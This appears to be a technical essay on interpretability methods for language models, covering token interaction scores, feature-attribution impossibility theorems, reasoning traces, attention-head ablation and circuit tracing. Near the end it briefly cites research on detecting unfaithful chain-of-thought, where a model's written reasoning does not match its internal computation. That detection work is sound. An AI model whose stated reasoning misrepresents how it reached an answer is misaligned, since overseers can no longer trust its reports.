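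These three effects add up to +0.08 in the full case, but the researchers' measure adds their absolute sizes, so it counts them as 2.16 units of faulty reasoning. Other patterns may contain the same phrases, so the total influence of Bob's actions could be larger than 0.08. One more run with the sentence about Bob deleted would measure that total. Swapping the two names would be even more informative, since a model that keeps track of who did what should swap its judgments too.

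The researchers treat cancellation as a sign of ambiguity. They found that positive and negative effects cancelled by 63 to 98 percent in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. But this percentage may reflect the chosen description rather than the model. When single words are counted as AND patterns, the researchers' formula gives 57 percent cancellation for one of the two equally short descriptions of the "not bad" example and 0 percent for the other.

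The paper's most convincing evidence comes from changing a word in a fluent prompt. In a third case, two men rob Andy, "a judge", at knifepoint. SaulLM's judgment was "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. The model's judgment therefore depends on the victim's occupation, which should not matter here. This conclusion does not require any theory about inference patterns. However, one case is not enough to establish a general bias, because if the model was close to switching answers, changing "Wednesday" to "Tuesday" might also have flipped its judgment.

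The reliability rule misses part of this problem. One pattern that combined the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings" fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the occupation changed from judge to volunteer. It still counts as reliable because "belongings" is a relevant phrase and none of the three is forbidden.

The study therefore shows that legal models respond to phrases that should not affect the judgment, at least in some masked or edited texts. It does not show that over half of their reasoning is incorrect, because an exact match with the masked outputs cannot establish that the patterns are steps in the model's computation.

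The order of the patterns also doesn't show how many reasoning steps the model took. The researchers found mostly low-order patterns and took this as evidence against long chains of reasoning. But a question about the capital of the state containing a city can take two steps even if the city is the only word that varies, which gives an interaction of order one. Recalling a memorized ten-word phrase takes one step, yet it can produce an interaction of order ten. The score also starts with the first token of the judgment, so it leaves out any reasoning that the DeepSeek model might write beforehand.

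### The impossibility theorems

The axe case shows how hard it is to use a score to predict what will happen when the prompt changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, such predictions can be no better than guessing.

Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete, or efficient, if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. A linear method, as they define it, scores each feature of an additive model using only that feature's own term. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

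A model with one input shows the problem. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 1. Completeness then requires the score to be 1. The output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 and keep rising past the actual input, or it might rise to 2 at an input of 0.9, fall to 1 at the actual input, and keep falling. Increasing the input slightly would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second, but the score is the same in both.

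Linearity extends the example to any number of inputs, because a model may depend on only one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the actual input and any score, some model has both. Suppose someone uses the score to decide between two hypotheses about that behaviour. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. In the worst case over all the models allowed,

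$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks are. One cannot rule out the bad cases without knowing more about the model.

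The theorems do not show how often trained networks are bad cases, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. None of the tests used language models.

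Adding interaction scores does not help with the continuous case. The models in the counterexample each depend on only one input, so their interaction scores are all zero and cannot be used to distinguish them.

Masking is different because each token has only two states, present or masked. A complete list of Möbius coefficients reproduces the model's output for every masked version of the prompt, so any question about those versions can be answered correctly from the list, and the theorems' limits don't apply. Condensing the coefficients into pair scores removes this guarantee, because models with different masked outputs can then get the same scores.

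Even the complete list of interactions covers only the original words and the mask. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their results extend to discrete features with more than a few values, and a position in a prompt can hold any of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Two models could have identical interactions for "not bad" and respond in opposite ways to "not terrible". Sparsity does not prevent this, because it limits only how the output varies when the original words are masked.

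Their remedy is to choose the question first and then run the model on the changes it concerns. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to ten features, and the test detects more than 90 percent of sensitive models with no false alarms. Questions about wording often take far fewer runs. For two words with ten alternatives each, testing every combination, including the original words, takes 121 runs and shows whether the interaction extends to similar phrases.

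### When the model writes out its reasoning

GPT-4o mini had to answer the trolley question in one word. Many models now write out their reasoning first, so a prompt token can affect the answer in two ways. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning text, which then affects the answer. With $x_S$ for the masked prompt, $r$ for a possible reasoning text and $a$ for the answer,

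$$P(a \mid x_S) = \sum_r P(r \mid x_S)\,P(a \mid x_S, r).$$

Suppose a model answers the Dallas question by first writing "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is". If we keep that text fixed while masking the prompt, $v$ may stay at 6 for every mask, because the text is enough to produce "Austin", and the interaction between "capital" and "Dallas" is then 0. If the model instead writes new reasoning for each masked prompt, $v$ might be 6, 1, 1 and 0 as before, which gives an interaction of 4.

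Both numbers are correct. The first measures the direct effect on the answer when the reasoning is held fixed, and the second also includes the effect that passes through the reasoning. A study that keeps the generated text fixed could therefore find no interaction even if the model combined the two facts in its written reasoning. Generating new text avoids this problem but requires many samples for each masked prompt.

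Scoring the whole response does not solve the problem either, because the score then includes every token of the reasoning. An interaction may therefore reflect the wording of the reasoning rather than the answer.

We can also mask or edit the reasoning text. Changing "Texas" to "California" in the fixed text should change the answer to "Sacramento" if the model relies on that step. If it still answers "Austin", it probably drew on the prompt or had settled on the answer in some other way. Editing the state is more informative than deleting it, because a capable model can easily fill in a missing state.

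*Tracing causal structure in LLM generated text*, a LessWrong post, applies simple gradient attribution to reasoning written by Qwen3-1.7B. The method links each piece of text to the earlier pieces that influenced it and removes the weak links, which leaves a graph that resembles a path of reasoning. The graph can suggest which sentences to edit. But each link measures only the influence of one piece on another, so the graph doesn't show whether two influences on the same sentence are additive or depend on each other. A path that looks logical is also weak evidence about how the model reasoned, since the sentences were already in a logical order.

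### Interactions between attention heads

The same methods can measure interactions between parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions.

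They then used the results to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the models chosen with ProxySPEX were more accurate than both those chosen with separate scores for each head and the best of 5,000 random choices. So the interactions help predict how the model performs without certain heads. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a much larger share of the variation in later layers than in earlier ones.

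Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none can use another's output. Their interaction must arise later, when other parts of the network combine or compare their outputs. A chain in which one head uses another's result would have to run across layers, so interactions between heads in the same late layer are not evidence of more reasoning steps near the end of the network.

Switching off heads could also create interactions within a layer, because the researchers made up for the missing heads by multiplying the output of the remaining ones by the inverse of the share of heads kept. If a layer has two heads that each add 1, the total with both is 2. The total with only one is also 2, because the correction doubles its output. If the total without either head is 0, the interaction is $2 - 2 - 2 + 0 = -2$, although the heads' contributions simply add up. The correction was the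 same in all the layers, so it does not by itself explain the increase with depth, but the experiment would be worth repeating without it.

Butler and colleagues distinguish between finding which combinations of inputs matter and finding how the model computes with them. That distinction still applies to experiments on heads instead of words. The experiment shows which heads the accuracy depends on, but not what information they carry.

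### Following features through the network

Circuit tracing tries to show what information the parts of a network carry. Researchers replace some of the network's layers with a version built from "features", patterns of activity that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "Texas". They then draw an attribution graph that links one prompt's tokens to the features, and the features to possible next tokens.

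*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question about Dallas. The researchers found an internal step that represents Texas and were able to manipulate it. Masking cannot provide this evidence, which matters because the model that memorized the phrase has no such step. They also found a shortcut working alongside the two-step route. Real models therefore need not match either of the two imaginary ones, and the interaction between "capital" and "Dallas" may come from both routes at once.

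Intermediate steps like Texas have been found in other prompts too. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features in attribution graphs by meaning. On a similar task with capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. A correctly labeled group does not establish how much the answer depends on it. Testing that would require changing the features and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

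Attribution graphs can also miss interactions. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains in a study of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4b-it, the method freezes the attention weights and other nonlinear parts at their values for the given prompt. This makes the model linear around that prompt, so the effects along the graph's links add up. The graph cannot show whether masking "capital" would make an attention head stop attending to "Dallas". Two features that activate a third only when both are present appear as two separate links, just like two features with additive effects.

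The missing information lies in how a head decides where to look. Each position produces a query vector $q$, and each earlier position produces a key vector $k$. The attention weight depends on their product. If both vectors are sums of features, with strengths $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$ and directions $u_a$ and $w_b$, then

$$q \cdot k = \sum_a\sum_b \alpha_a\,\beta_b\,(u_a \cdot w_b).$$

Each term contains one feature from each position and disappears if either is missing, so it is an interaction in the same sense as an AND of two tokens. For example, a feature for "needs a state" at one position might combine with a feature for "is a state" at another.

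*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of features to explain attention patterns and adds them to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for the directions in which queries and keys match. In large language models, some of these directions represent categories of meaning and others bind pieces of information together. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into readable rules, in which one feature followed by another makes an output feature more or less likely.

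These pairs explain why information moves between two positions, which a token interaction cannot do, but they don't show that the movement matters for the response. Tracing also becomes harder when the model writes out its reasoning, because each generated token has its own graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) therefore traces only selected reasoning tokens to find written steps that do not match the internal computation.

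Combining the two kinds of measurement would test the Dallas explanation more directly than either alone. An experiment could record the activity of the "Texas" features on the full prompt, hold it fixed, and repeat the four runs with "capital" and "Dallas" each masked or present. If the model uses only the two-step route, masking "Dallas" should no longer affect the answer, and the interaction should fall from 4 to about 0. If it falls only to 1, the model has another way of combining the two words, such as a memorized phrase or a representation of Texas that the tracing missed.
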